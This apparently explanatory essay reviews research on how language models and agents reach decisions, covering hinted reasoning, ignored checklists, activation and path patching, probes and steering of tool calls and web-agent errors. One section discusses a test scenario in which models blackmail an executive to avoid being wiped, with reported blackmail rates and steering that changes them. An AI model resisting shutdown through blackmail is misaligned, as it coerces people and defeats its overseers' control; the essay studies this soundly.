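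The last step gives Y(0, M(1)) in the notation used for the shopping agent, with the hint as the cause and the reasoning as the mediator. The prompt has no hint, but the reasoning is what the model wrote when it had one. Here, constructing this nested counterfactual only requires copying and pasting the reasoning.

The hinted answer became more common as the researchers copied more of the reasoning. The increase was usually gradual, without a jump at any one sentence. The hint also made the model question itself less readily, since the word "Wait", which often introduces a second thought, appeared 30% less often with a hint. Macar and colleagues call this nudged reasoning. On their account, the model does work towards its answer through the text, but the hint biases many small choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to go back and check.

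The rising curve is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the researchers picked reasoning that had ended in the hinted answer. If a model without a hint happened to arrive at B, copying more and more of its reasoning into a fresh prompt should also make B more common. Repeating the experiment with such unhinted reasoning would show how much of the curve's shape comes from the hint.

The transplant also does not measure how much of the hint's effect bypasses the text. Measuring that requires the reverse transplant, placing reasoning written without the hint under a prompt that contains it, which gives Y(1, M(0)).

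Macar and colleagues found a similar pattern in hiring decisions. They had another model, Qwen3-8B, decide whether to interview candidates for an IT job, using identical CVs under names that suggested a Black woman or a White man. Models almost never mention ethnicity or gender in such decisions, but the name affected which other considerations came up. In a regression, the sentences in the reasoning accounted for an average of 77.5% of the name's effect on the decision.

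This figure may be too high, because the regression used only which sentences appeared, without resampling. Macar and colleagues point out that when the model writes "Therefore, the answer is no", it rejects the candidate 99% of the time, but the sentence has almost no effect because the earlier reasoning has already determined the answer. Their resampling gives a better idea of which sentences matter. When the model wrote a reminder that it only had to decide whether to offer an interview, the chance of a yes rose by roughly one to eight percentage points, depending on the CV.

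### Checklists that the model fills in and then ignores

When a model reasons in free text, it is hard to determine how an edit to the reasoning should change the answer. In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by using tasks where a fixed rule turns an intermediate structure into the answer. In one task, a model grades a chemistry answer by marking each item on a checklist true or false, and the grade is the number of items marked true. If someone changes one item from true to false, the grade should drop by one.

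The researchers tested 12 models on four such tasks. When a model had filled in the structure correctly, they introduced an error, and when it had made a mistake, they corrected it. They then presented the edited version to the model as its own work and asked only for the final answer. The table gives averages over the 12 models.

| Task | What the model fills in first | Answer agrees with the model's own version | Answer follows the edited version | Both |
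|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade a chemistry answer | Checklist | 63% | 58% | 46% |
| Check a factual claim | Yes-or-no answers to smaller questions | 70% | 55% | 46% |
| Check a claim against a table | Query to run on the table | 29% | 48% | 22% |
| Predict a program's output | Variables' values at each line | 46% | 30% | 23% |

Somov and colleagues conclude from the gap between the third column and the last that models treat these structures as influential context rather than as the basis of their answers. But part of this gap would arise even if models always based their answers on the structure but sometimes misapplied the rule. If a model applied the rule correctly to 70% of the original structures and 70% of the edited ones, and its errors were independent, it would be right on both versions in only 49% of cases.

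Comparing the third and fourth columns is fairer. The models followed edited checklists almost as often as their own, and they followed edited table queries more often than their own. They failed most clearly when predicting a program's output. The largest model, Qwen3-235B, gave an answer consistent with its own record of the variables in 74% of cases, but followed the edited record in only 17%. A plausible explanation is that it worked out the answer directly from the program. Careless errors are unlikely to explain the drop, since smaller and less accurate models followed the edits more often.

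Whether this is a fault depends on what the structure is for. In one of the paper's examples, a program adds 1 to 3 and doubles the result, and the edited record gives the sum as 7. A model that still answers 8 has ignored its supposed reasoning but given the program's correct output. If a doctor corrects an item on a diagnostic checklist, however, the final diagnosis should take the correction into account. The models followed edits that corrected errors less often than edits that introduced them. But corrections were possible only where the model had already made a mistake, and those cases may simply be harder.

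More explicit instructions had mixed effects. When the prompt described the edited structure as the ultimate truth, Qwen3-32B's result for fact-checking in the last column rose from 50% to 76%, but Qwen3-235B's fell from 10% to 1%. Training a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, to prefer answers that follow the edit raised its result for grading from 52% to 73%. In fact-checking, the same training raised its accuracy from 63% to 92% but did not make it more responsive to edits.

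Handing the last step to an external tool worked better. The model only had to pass the structure to a program, which computed the answer. This reduced the gap to less than three percentage points in most of the combinations of model and task tested. The exceptions included two small models on the grading task, which had gaps of 26 and 18 points and seemed to have trouble writing a correct tool call.

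The tool repairs the system, but it doesn't show that the model has begun to rely on the structure, because the model now only has to copy the edited version for the program to carry out. Accuracy also fell, from 49% to 28% for claims about tables and from 40% to 30% for program outputs, probably because the program carries out a mistaken structure exactly, while a model can still reach the right answer despite the mistake.

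Written steps matter more when a model can't easily do without them. In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) gave models lists of facts about invented words and asked questions that required looking up two to six facts in sequence. When the researchers changed the result of one step in the text, Qwen3-4B gave the answer implied by the change in 88.2% of cases. When they left the text alone and replaced the activations at that step with those from a run with a different result, the model gave the answer implied by that other result in 76.9% of cases.

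The researchers conclude that editing the text overstates how much a model relies on its stated steps. Replacing activations may also understate it, because the original word remains in the text and parts of the network can still read it. Replacing the activations for the underlying fact in the prompt changed only 83% of answers, which the researchers treat as the upper limit for this method. A smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, relied less on its written steps as the chain grew longer. Replacing activations changed 68.4% of its answers with two steps and 29.7% with six.

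### From a sentence to a motive

In the blackmail scenario, self-preservation may still have motivated the model even though sentences about it had little effect, because the experiment only changed the sentences. Suppose the threat of being wiped changes the model's activations in a way that produces both a sentence about survival and a plan to use the affair. Removing the sentence would then have no effect on the plan, even if the motive fully explained the decision, because the sentence and the plan would both be results of that motive.

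The motive could also act through other sentences. A statement that Johnson will wipe Alex in seven minutes conveys much the same thing as one that Alex must survive, but its label and wording differ. If either is enough to cause the action, removing one will change little, as with Kimi's several reasons for adding a warning to the investor email. The prompt also remains in place, and the version that Macar and colleagues used instructs Alex to consider what its situation implies for its ability to keep pursuing its goals.

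Macar and colleagues don't regard their result as definitive, and they accept that a model's internal state may differ from what it writes. They consider the result suggestive because models often have to write out their goals and conclusions to solve complex problems. This argument works well for long calculations, such as looking up six facts in sequence. It is weaker for a motive like self-preservation, because the emails already mention the wipe and a model hardly needs several written steps to work out that the wipe affects it.

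Anthropic's experiments on the prompt show that the threat of replacement can have a large total effect. DeepSeek-R1's blackmail rate rose from zero to 66% when the researchers added the threat alone. Qwen3-235B never blackmailed Johnson under the threat alone, and did so in only 9% of runs when there was also a conflict of goals, so the effect may differ between models. Even a large effect does not prove that the model wants to survive, because it might resist replacement if it thinks the company is making a mistake.

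To narrow this down, an investigator could combine the two methods by running the scenario with and without the threat. In half of the runs of each kind, they could replace every sentence that mentions the wipe or survival with one the model generates at the same point that mentions neither. If the threat still makes blackmail more likely in the runs with replaced sentences, it must be affecting the decision by some route other than the written reasoning about it.

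There is some evidence that changing the activations can affect the decision. *Steering blackmail through a model's emotional state* describes an experiment with Gemma 3 12B in the same scenario. The researcher derived a direction in the model's activations from 20 pairs of sentences, with one sentence in each pair sounding desperate and the other calm. Steering towards calm reduced the blackmail rate from 67% to 13%, and steering towards desperation raised it to 80%. With only 15 to 20 runs per condition, the increase could easily be due to chance, but the decrease probably isn't.

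The researcher tested random directions only at twice this strength, where they made the model's output nonsense. The reduction to 13% therefore has no matching control, although the model still wrote coherently in all the runs that produced that figure. The steering was also active while the model was reasoning, so it may have reduced blackmail by changing the written reasoning rather than by affecting the decision directly. To separate these two effects, an experiment would have to keep the written reasoning fixed and change only the activations.

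## Experiments on internal activations: following a decision through the network

The simplest way to keep the written reasoning fixed is to study decisions a model makes before it writes anything. Between the prompt and the first word of the answer, the model only computes activations, and a researcher who runs the model on their own computer can overwrite any of them.

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and keeps a long list of numbers for each one. This list is called the token's running state, or residual stream. The network updates it in a series of layers. In each layer, components called attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and a block called an MLP computes something new from each token's own state. Every component reads the running state and adds its result to it. After the last layer, the network turns the final token's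 state into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model, has 12 layers with 12 heads each.

In a causal graph of this process, the prompt is the cause, the components are mediators and the scores are the outcome. The network's design fixes the arrows, so researchers don't have to guess them. But the complete graph has far too many arrows to be a useful explanation, so the task is to find the few that matter for a particular decision.

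### Copying activations from one run into another

Activation patching tests one component at a time. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome".

1. Run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save its activations.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", but overwrite one component's activations with the saved ones.
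3. Measure how much the score for "Paris" has risen relative to the score for "Rome".
4. Repeat this for the other components.

The choice of prompts determines what the test can find. These two prompts differ only in the landmark, so patching finds components that handle the landmark and misses those that make the model name a city at all. Patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt would instead find components that handle the language.

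In the notation used for the shopping agent, the landmark is A and the component's activation is M, so the patched run gives Y(0, M(1)). Activation patching therefore measures a natural indirect effect.

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) applied Pearl's definitions to language models in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*. After "The nurse said that", the model in their example gave "she" a probability of 22.4% and "he" 3.1%. After "The man said that", the probabilities were 2.4% and 31.5%. To find out which neurons carry this difference, they left "nurse" in the prompt and set selected neurons to the values they take for "man". In a related test on GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads, changing 10 heads had as much effect as changing all of them. Many heads reduced the effect, so a small selection that leaves those out can match the total even if the other 134 also have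 effects.

In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues used a variant called causal tracing to study how a model recalls facts. They added random noise to the prompt's activations, then restored the original values piece by piece to see which ones brought back the right answer. Heimersheim and Nanda now prefer to use a second, real prompt instead of noise, partly because the model can recover the right answer by itself if the noise is slightly weaker.

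Patching can also go in the other direction. Suppose a model answers only one of two prompts correctly. Copying a component from the successful run into the unsuccessful one tests whether that component is sufficient to restore the answer. Copying it from the unsuccessful run into the successful one tests whether it is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two tests can give different results. If the answer requires two components, breaking either one loses the answer, but restoring only one doesn't bring it back. If either component is enough by itself, restoring one brings the answer back, but breaking only one has no effect.

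The two directions correspond to the two indirect effects in the shopping example, 0.10 with the label off and 0.35 with it on. An analyst who patches in only one direction may miss a component that matters.

### Following one connection at a time

Patching a component changes what every later component receives. If an early head affects the answer, it may do so directly or by changing a later head. Path patching separates these routes by sending the early head's new output to the later head alone. The experimenter computes what the later head would output if it received this new input while all other heads kept their original values. They then insert that result into a run on the original prompt and let everything after it respond. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) gives a formal definition in which the early head is the sender, the later head is the receiver, and the heads held at their original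 values are frozen.

The early head thus takes its new value for one receiver and its old value for all the others, as a recanting witness would have to. The experimenter can do this in a network by setting the input to each connection separately.

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced path patching to explain how GPT-2 small chooses a name to end a sentence. In one example, Mary and John go to a store and the sentence breaks off after "John gave a drink to", so the next word should be "Mary". The model scores the right name above the other in 99.3% of such sentences. Path patching also uses a second prompt, which the researchers made by replacing the names with three unrelated ones. This removes the information needed to choose.

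They traced the path backwards from the output. Patching the direct connections to the output revealed a few late heads that draw information from "Mary" and copy the name. Patching the connections into those heads revealed earlier ones that turn the late heads' attention away from "John". These earlier heads depend on others that respond when a name appears a second time. The full explanation has 26 heads in seven groups and forms a causal pathway with several mediators between the repeated name and the answer.

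The explanation has gaps, though. Wang and colleagues counted a connection as direct even when it ran through MLPs, which they did not investigate in detail. Yet the model can't do the task when all the MLPs after the first layer are disabled. The researchers also found heads that consistently lower the score of the right answer, and backup heads that start copying the name only when the usual ones are disabled. Because the backups compensate, disabling the usual heads makes them look less important than they are. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which backups made up for about 70% of the loss, so an experimenter would have seen only about 30% of the original effect.

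*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) later extended the method to any set of paths, so researchers can test a complete hypothesis about a network at once. Patching each component separately takes many runs, but *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes a way to estimate all the effects from the network's gradients in two forward passes and one backward pass. Other software searches for the important connections automatically, but *APP* (2025) warns that the software's results can be noisy and can omit components that lower performance.

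### A better action that is readable but not chosen

To test whether a model represents something, researchers often train a linear probe, which predicts it from a weighted sum of activations. Vig and colleagues warned that a probe may find information the model never uses, and that it is hard to separate what the probe has learned from what the model has learned. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) investigated the first problem in agents.

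The experiments tested three models, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-32B and GPT-OSS-20B, on two kinds of task. In the grid task, the agent has 24 steps to reach a goal in a 5 × 5 grid and sees only the four neighbouring cells. The prompt lists everything it has seen so far. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, the agent has to buy a product that fits an instruction. The agents often repeated themselves. In the grid task, Qwen2.5-7B went back and forth between the same moves on 81% of the maps and reached the goal on only 13%.

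As with Okcu and colleagues' agent, such moves may come from a wrong judgement or from a failure to act on a correct one. Luo and colleagues read the activations from the prompt that leads to the action, before the model writes anything, instead of questioning the model separately.

For each possible move in the grid, the researchers calculated the remaining distance to the goal on the map seen so far, treating unseen cells as free, and trained a probe to predict these distances. In the shop, they took pairs of products that the model might click on, let the model continue 40 times from each, and trained a probe to predict which product led to the higher average reward. The table compares the probes with the models' own choices.

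| Setting and model | Model chose the better action | Probe picked it | Probe right, model wrong | Probe wrong, model right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, Qwen2.5-7B | 41.4% | 97.9% | 58.3% | 1.8% |
| Grid, GPT-OSS-20B | 62.3% | 99.7% | 37.5% | 0.1% |
| Grid, Qwen2.5-32B | 64.2% | 98.2% | 34.2% | 0.2% |
| Shop, Qwen2.5-7B | 48.7% | 84.3% | 43.9% | 8.3% |
| Shop, GPT-OSS-20B | 55.2% | 82.3% | 39.8% | 12.7% |
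| Shop, Qwen2.5-32B | 49.9% | 80.2% | 39.8% | 9.5% |

In 34.2% to 58.3% of grid states and 39.8% to 43.9% of shop states, the model chose the worse action although the probe identified the better one. The opposite was much rarer, but this asymmetry means little by itself because the researchers trained the probes on the right answers but did not train the models.

In the shop task, the models chose the better product about half of the time, no better than chance. For Qwen2.5-7B, the probe was right 83% of the time when the model was right and 86% of the time when it was wrong, so the model's choice was almost unrelated to the information the probe could read. This may be partly because the researchers kept only pages where the model clicked on different products when sampled repeatedly, which removed the clear-cut choices.

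It is less certain that the models had worked out which action was better. The grid probe beats a simple rule that ignores obstacles, even where an obstacle forces a detour, so the activations must contain more than the straight distance to the goal. But the map can also be read from the activations, so a probe might combine pieces of it into a ranking that the model never computes. A probe that takes a weighted sum can do only a little of this computation, but that may be enough on a 5 × 5 grid.

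### Why pushing along the probe's direction did little

Luo and colleagues used steering to change the readable value and test whether it influences the choice. In the grid, they added the smallest change to the activations that would make the probe's reading favour the better move by a chosen amount. They used a similar edit in the shop. The models' preferences hardly changed. A larger change along the probe's direction had some effect at certain layers, but the pattern was not consistent across the two settings.

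For example, suppose two activations are a = v + n and b = n, where v is how much better one action is than another and n is something irrelevant, such as the length of the page. A probe can recover v exactly by computing a − b. But if the later layers base the choice on a + b, which equals v + 2n, and n varies a lot, the model will often choose the worse action.

To steer along the probe's direction, we raise a by one and lower b by one. The probe's reading goes up by two, but a + b stays the same, and so does the choice. But when v rises by one, a rises by one and b doesn't change. If we imitate that change, a + b rises by one and the choice shifts towards the better action.

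Luo and colleagues' alternative, Natural Value Transport, imitates such natural changes. In the grid, they used pairs of prompts that were identical except that one cell was an obstacle in one and free in the other. For each pair, they recorded the change in the decoded distances, Δv, and the change in the activations, Δh. They then found the matrix B that minimises

Σ ‖Δh − BΔv‖² + λ‖B‖²,

where the last term keeps the entries of B small. A probe predicts value from activations, whereas B predicts activations from value. To favour an action, the researchers multiply the desired change in value by B and add the result to the activations. In the shop, each pair consists of two products on the same page.

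This edit more consistently shifted preferences towards the action that the probe favoured, especially in late layers. Neither random edits of the same size nor edits from a scrambled version of the method reliably reproduced the pattern.

The researchers then let the probe pick an action at each step and used the edit to push the model towards it.

| Setting and model | Measure | Without steering | With steering |
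|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, Qwen2.5-7B | Goals reached | 14% | 30% |
| Grid, GPT-OSS-20B | Goals reached | 58% | 64% |
| Grid, Qwen2.5-32B | Goals reached | 59% | 68% |
| Shop, Qwen2.5-7B | Average reward (0 to 1) | 0.473 | 0.501 |
| Shop, GPT-OSS-20B | Average reward (0 to 1) | 0.417 | 0.458 |
| Shop, Qwen2.5-32B | Average reward (0 to 1) | 0.358 | 0.452 |

All six results improved, but the grid test used only 100 maps, so the gains of 6 and 9 points could be due to chance. The researchers also compared the steered runs only with unsteered ones. An agent stuck between two cells might get free after almost any disturbance, so they should have included a random edit in this comparison too. Qwen2.5-7B still failed on 70% of the maps, although the probe could pick the best move in about 98% of states.

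The edit may also work without making the model use its information about value. When a cell becomes an obstacle, the best move often changes, and late activations may already reflect the model's new choice as well as the new distances. The matrix B would then partly push the model towards a particular move. Fitting B only on pairs of prompts where the model's choice stayed the same would help rule this out.

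So information can be readable from a network without lying on the pathway to the decision, as Chen and colleagues' result also suggested. Training Qwen2.5-7B to read the map better would probably do little to improve its navigation. But the failure of the probe's direction doesn't prove that the network doesn't use the value. In the invented example, v affects the choice, but n outweighs it.

### One changed verb and the decision to call a tool

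In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) worked backward from an agent's decision to call a tool or answer in text. They studied mainly Qwen3-8B with its written reasoning switched off. Every tool call opens with a special marker, so the first token shows which option the model chose.

Each prompt contained instructions, a description of a tool for writing files, a template for tool calls and a programming task. The researchers made pairs of prompts that differed in a single verb, such as "Save the function body" and "Explore the function body". They kept 500 pairs in which the first prompt led to a tool call and the second to a text answer. They used 300 pairs to find the mechanism and 200 to test it.

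They first copied the running state of one token at one layer from the "save" run into the "explore" run. In early layers, copying the state at the verb produced a tool call. In later layers, the copy had to be made at the last token of the prompt, where the model computes its answer. At layer 24 of 36, copying the last token's state produced a call in all 200 test pairs. Copying this state at the end of the network would always transfer the answer, but the result at layer 24 is informative because it shows that the decision has already reached the last token by then.

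The complete state contains much more than this decision. To isolate the relevant part, Gong and colleagues averaged the difference between the paired states over the 300 pairs. The result is a single direction, which they call the tool-call vector. They added it to or subtracted it from the state at layer 24 without changing the prompt.

| Situation | Intervention | Tool calls before | Tool calls after |
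|---|---|---|---|
| "Explore" requests | Add the vector | 0% | 100% |
| "Save" requests | Subtract the vector | 100% | 0% |
| Requests that imply an action without naming it | Subtract the vector | 100% | 6.9% |
| Long support conversations, model about to answer in text | Add the vector | 0% | 70.0% |
| Long support conversations, model about to call a tool | Subtract the vector | 99.5% | 63.0% |

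Adding the vector raised the marker's score by 7.39, slightly more than the average gap of 7.17 between the two kinds of request. In the support conversations, which had 16 to 43 tools and thousands of tokens of history, a random vector of the same length changed almost nothing. The tool-call vector therefore has a specific effect there, but most calls still occurred after it was removed.

The effect also varied across the seven models tested. In similar conversations, adding each model's own vector produced a call in 7.5% to 92.0% of cases, and subtracting it prevented 36.7% to 97.0% of calls. The 7.5% was for Qwen3.5-4B. The researchers had estimated its vector from support conversations of the same kind, so unfamiliar material can't explain the weak result.

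### Components that hold the call back

The gap between "save" and "explore" requests along the vector grows sharply in layers 20 to 23. In those layers, MLPs account for 78% of the components' output along the vector, and attention heads account for the rest. To look inside the MLPs, Gong and colleagues used transcoders, which approximate an MLP's output as a sum of many features, each with its own direction. Features more active for "explore" requests contributed about twice as much to the gap as features more active for "save" requests. Most of the important ones pushed against the vector, away from a tool call.

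The researchers then switched off the five strongest of these suppressing features, out of 655,360 in the four layers. The call rate on "explore" requests rose from 3.0% to 25.5%. Switching off random features from the same layers gave a rate of 2.5%. The five features are therefore causes of the text answer, but removing them closed only about 9% of the internal gap, and the model still answered three quarters of the requests in text.

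Gong and colleagues conclude that the prompt makes a tool call the default and that verbs like "explore" suppress it. The result for the five features supports the claim about suppression, but whether a tool call is the default depends on the baseline. The model called the tool in 86.7% of tasks with a neutral verb such as "handle" or "process", and in 32.3% with the task alone and no verb. Compared with the no-verb baseline, "save" raises the rate by 68 points and "explore" lowers it by 32, so the verb triggers calls more than it suppresses them.

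The effect of a verb also depends on the available tool. "Review" led to a tool call in 4% of requests when the tool wrote files and in 100% when it submitted reviews. The suppressing features may therefore respond to a mismatch between the request and the tool as much as to the verb.

The researchers also tested the pathway from the MLPs through the vector to the decision. They replaced the MLP outputs in layers 20 to 23 at the last token with those from the paired run. Then, at layer 24, they restored either the original state's position along the vector or the rest of the original state.

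| Condition | "Explore" requests: tool calls | "Save" requests: tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 3.0% | 100% |
| MLP outputs swapped | 95.0% | 93.0% |
| Swapped, position along the vector restored | 0.0% | 100% |
| Swapped, everything else restored | 99.5% | 58.0% |

For "explore" requests, the MLPs' effect on the decision passes through the vector. Resetting the position along the vector undoes the swap completely, and resetting everything else doesn't undo it at all. For "save" requests, the swap itself prevented few calls, but restoring everything except the position along the vector cut calls to 58%, even though this brings the state closer to its original value. The rest of the state must therefore affect these decisions too, in a way that depends on the position along the vector.

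The study gives a second example of information that can be read from the activations before it controls the decision. A probe could distinguish the two kinds of request at the last token with high accuracy from layer 1 onwards. But the researchers also estimated a separate vector for each of several neighbouring layers, and subtracting it left 45.7% of calls in place at layer 22, 12.0% at layer 23 and none at layer 24.

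### Necessity and sufficiency

A patching result holds for a particular pair of prompts, with the rest of the run left unchanged. Even within those limits, showing that a set of components is sufficient may prove little. Gong and colleagues used an automatic search to find 18 components that seemed central to the tool-call decision. Copying their outputs from "save" runs into "explore" runs recovered nearly all of the difference in score. But 18 components chosen at random recovered 98% of the difference, presumably because the same information travels through many parts of the network. In the other direction, replacing the 18 central components in "save" runs removed only 60% of the difference, so they clearly matter, but the decision also depends on other components.

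If steering produces an action by adding a direction, the later layers respond to that direction, but the model may never use it on an ordinary prompt. Patching has less of this problem because it inserts values that the network computed for a real prompt, while steering can go far beyond such values. In the grid, one unit of Luo and colleagues' edit is meant to change the relative distance of two moves by one step, and their controller multiplied this by 12.5 for both Qwen models. On an open grid, two moves differ by at most two steps. These large edits shifted the preference, but they don't show how much a difference of ordinary size contributes to the choice.

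Subtracting a direction is also weaker evidence of necessity than it sounds. Gong and colleagues call their vector necessary because subtracting it stops tool calls. But the subtraction moves the state towards that of an "explore" request, so it may oppose the call rather than remove its cause. Restoring the position along the vector after the MLP swap is better evidence, because it stops a specific cause from acting through the vector and leaves the rest of the swap in place.

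A more direct test of necessity removes the state's component along a direction. If h is the state and d is a direction of length one, the new state is h − (h·d)d. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, did this in two models playing ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player can cooperate or exploit the other. The players exchanged messages before each round, and the researchers derived the direction from the difference between messages about mutual benefit and messages about self-interest. Removing it each time the models chose an action made them switch between their two actions more often.

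Lorè and colleagues replayed whole games because each action becomes part of the next round's prompt, so a small change in one choice can grow or disappear later. The tests in the support conversations measured only the next decision. If subtracting the vector makes an agent answer in text, the agent might still call the same tool one turn later.

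## When internal tracing explains only part of a failure: web agents that name missing page elements

Gong, Han and colleagues could trace the decision to call a tool because they wrote the prompts in pairs that differed by a single verb. An agent working on a real website receives long prompts that change after every action and weren't designed for an experiment. Aghzal, Geva and colleagues tried similar methods on web agents in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026).

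The researchers ran Qwen2.5-7B on 300 tasks on live websites, with up to ten steps per task. At each step, the prompt contained the task, a simplified description of the page, a list of available actions and a record of up to three earlier steps. The model had to write one sentence of reasoning and then copy an action from the list. Of the 2,071 actions it gave, 32.6% weren't on the list. For example, when asked to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on the car dealer CarMax's website, it tried to type into a search box that wasn't listed, although it could have clicked a link labelled "Shop".

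The researchers translated the activations at each layer into the word they would produce if the network stopped there. In failed steps, the late layers favoured labels such as "Search", "Find" and "Explore". The model seems to settle on a plan that would work on most websites and then name the element the plan requires. This describes the errors, but it doesn't explain why the model follows the list on one page and not on another.

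### Predicting and correcting the error

Aghzal and colleagues trained linear probes to predict from the model's activations whether an action would be invalid. A probe applied at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, reached an AUC of 0.80 on tasks left out of its training. AUC (area under the curve), which Karvonen and colleagues also used to score their predictors, is 0.5 for guessing. An AUC of 0.80 means that, given one invalid and one valid action, the probe rates the valid one as more likely to be invalid about one time in five.

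The researchers infer that the model has already committed to the invalid action by then. But some pages probably make the error more likely, perhaps because they have no search box, and a probe could predict errors by recognising those pages before the model had decided anything. A probe predicts errors much better once the model starts writing the selector, the text that identifies an element on the page, even when it uses only the first layer's activations. One layer can't compute much, so this probe may mostly detect what the model has just written.

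The researchers then steered the model along the probes' directions, towards valid actions.

| Where they steered | Strength | Invalid actions corrected | Valid actions broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of the prompt, layer 18 | 40 | 41.5% | 10.8% |
| Start of the selector field, layer 17 | 40 | 85.4% | 7.0% |
| Start of the selector field, layer 17 | 80 | 0.0% | 96.9% |
| First word of the selector itself, layer 18 | 40 | 46.3% | 19.4% |

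The error is partly predictable before the model writes anything, but it is still mostly reversible a sentence later, when the 85% correction occurs. This conflicts with the assumption in many tracing methods that a decision forms at one moment. Steering at the end of the prompt may also work less well because the probe's direction is the wrong one to steer along, as it was for Luo and colleagues.

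The published percentages fit a test on 41 invalid and 129 valid actions, so 85.4% is probably 35 out of 41. It is the best result from 30 combinations of position, layer and steering strength. If these rates held in general, steering all of 1,000 actions would correct about 278 of the 326 invalid ones and break about 47 of the 674 valid ones. That would leave about 95 invalid actions, about half of them caused by the steering.

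"Corrected" here means only that the new action is on the list, so an agent that clicked the same useless link on every page would get a perfect score. Li and Li (2026), in *When Does Correction Become Repair?*, measured how much such a count can leave out. Their models chose whether to call a tool, ask for information, answer directly or decline. Steering Phi-3.5-mini produced a net gain of 55 correct decisions. Of the 200 wrong decisions it was applied to, steering corrected 107 and changed 46 to a different wrong decision. It also made 52 of the 93 correct decisions it was applied to wrong.

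### Looking for the components responsible

An explanation like the one Wang and colleagues gave for GPT-2 small would name the components that produce the invalid action. Searching for them assumes that a few components are mostly responsible for it. Aghzal and colleagues tested this assumption by disturbing one component at a time in steps where the model had chosen a valid action. They amplified an MLP's output tenfold or added noise to an attention head.

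Most of these changes had little effect. When one did break the action, the model tended to produce strings like "VA R-1000000000", which look nothing like natural errors such as "Search make, model, or keyword". This is only weak evidence about the natural errors, because tenfold amplification probably puts the network into states that no ordinary prompt produces.

Changing several components together worked slightly better. The best of several dozen combinations tripled the output of every head in layer 22 and halved the output of the MLPs in layers 22 to 24. It corrected 8.9% of invalid actions and broke 2.4% of valid ones. Also tripling the output of the heads in layer 27 broke 27.6% of valid actions and corrected fewer invalid ones.

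Aghzal and colleagues conclude that the computation is spread across many components. This is plausible, but multiplying outputs by a fixed factor is a crude test. If a head has picked up the wrong information from the page, tripling its output won't correct it. Steering at one token in one layer corrected far more errors than scaling did, which means that much of what determines the action can be changed in one place, even if many components contribute to it.

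### Which part of the list matters?

The researchers examined steps in which the model began its selector with "Search" to find which part of the prompt was responsible. They added noise to one part of the prompt at a time, then restored the original activations piece by piece. The probability of "Search" was 0.67 with noise in the task description and 0.33 with noise in the list of actions. In the second case, restoring activations raised it by up to 0.36.

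The drop shows that the list matters, but we learn little more from the recovery. The recovery was largest in the last of the model's 28 layers, apparently at the token from which the model predicts the next word. Restoring the state there almost guarantees the original answer, because little computation remains after that point. Restoring only an attention or MLP output raised the probability by less than 0.08.

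So the list influences the model's choice of an element that the list doesn't contain. The cause could be a missing entry, an entry with a similar name or the length of the list, and noise disrupts all three at once. Aghzal and colleagues couldn't try a change like swapping the Colosseum for the Louvre, because they didn't know which property of the list to change. Editing one property at a time, as investigators did with the note that DeepSeek R1 found, could narrow down the cause.

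### When the agent has a second source

In about half of the valid steps, the agent had already used the same selector earlier in the run, so the model could still recover it from its record of past actions when the researchers added noise to the list. The noise changed the model's decision only when the list was the sole source of the selector.

An analyst who tested these paths one at a time could wrongly conclude that the agent uses neither. Similarly, removing one of Kimi's reasons for a warning changed little while the others remained. To find both paths, the analyst has to keep one blocked while testing the other.

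The backup heads that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small cause the same problem inside a network. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found similar compensation in several models, and *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured it in the same name-choosing task. The right name normally scores 2.57 higher than the wrong one. Removing the three main heads that copy the name reduces this lead by only 0.28, because eight backup heads take over.

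Their method removes the main components S first and then tests each remaining component u:

score(u) = effect of removing u when S is already gone − effect of removing u when S is in place.

A completely idle backup has no effect while S is working, so it looks the same as an irrelevant component until S is removed. The method ranked the known backups above other heads with an AUC of 0.94, compared with 0.67 for the best method that examined only the intact network. But the analyst has to know the main path already, and nobody knows the main path behind the web agent's invalid actions.

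### Pairs that stop being comparable

Patching between two runs requires prompts that differ in one known respect. Aghzal and colleagues tried to create such pairs by deleting the valid action the model had chosen at the first step and running the model again. The model then produced an invalid action in only 38% of cases. The two runs also diverged quickly. One step later, the model chose the same element in both runs in 28% of cases, and the pages it had reached shared only about half of their words.

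The researchers conclude that they can't use paired runs here. Their conclusion is convincing for later steps, where the pages differ, but less so for the first step, where the page and task are the same and only one entry in the list has changed. The 38% could therefore serve as pairs for studying that one decision. Gong, Han and colleagues likewise kept only the pairs that behaved as required. Studying these pairs would explain errors caused by deleting an entry, which may arise differently from natural errors. It wouldn't identify the step that decided the outcome of a whole run, which researchers study by replaying runs.

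### What a change of format revealed

The original prompts listed the actions in JSON. When Aghzal and colleagues replaced the JSON with a numbered list of the same elements and applied the same steering vector, the share of invalid actions that the vector corrected fell from 85.4% to 58.1% (probably 18 out of 31). At half the strength, the share fell from 75.6% to 41.9%.

If the direction represented something like "this element is missing from the page", punctuation shouldn't matter much. The researchers conclude that the direction mixes information about the error and the format.

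However, the model also had to answer in the new format. In JSON, it wrote the selector before the element's visible label, but in the numbered format it wrote the label first. It had then already named the element when it reached the selector, so steering at that point may have come too late. Changing the format of the list but not of the answer would distinguish between these two explanations.

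Either way, nobody could have used the original success rate to predict the drop. That rate shows that a push at one point changes the outcome under the tested conditions. It doesn't show what the push replaced or counteracted, so it doesn't indicate which prompt changes would matter.

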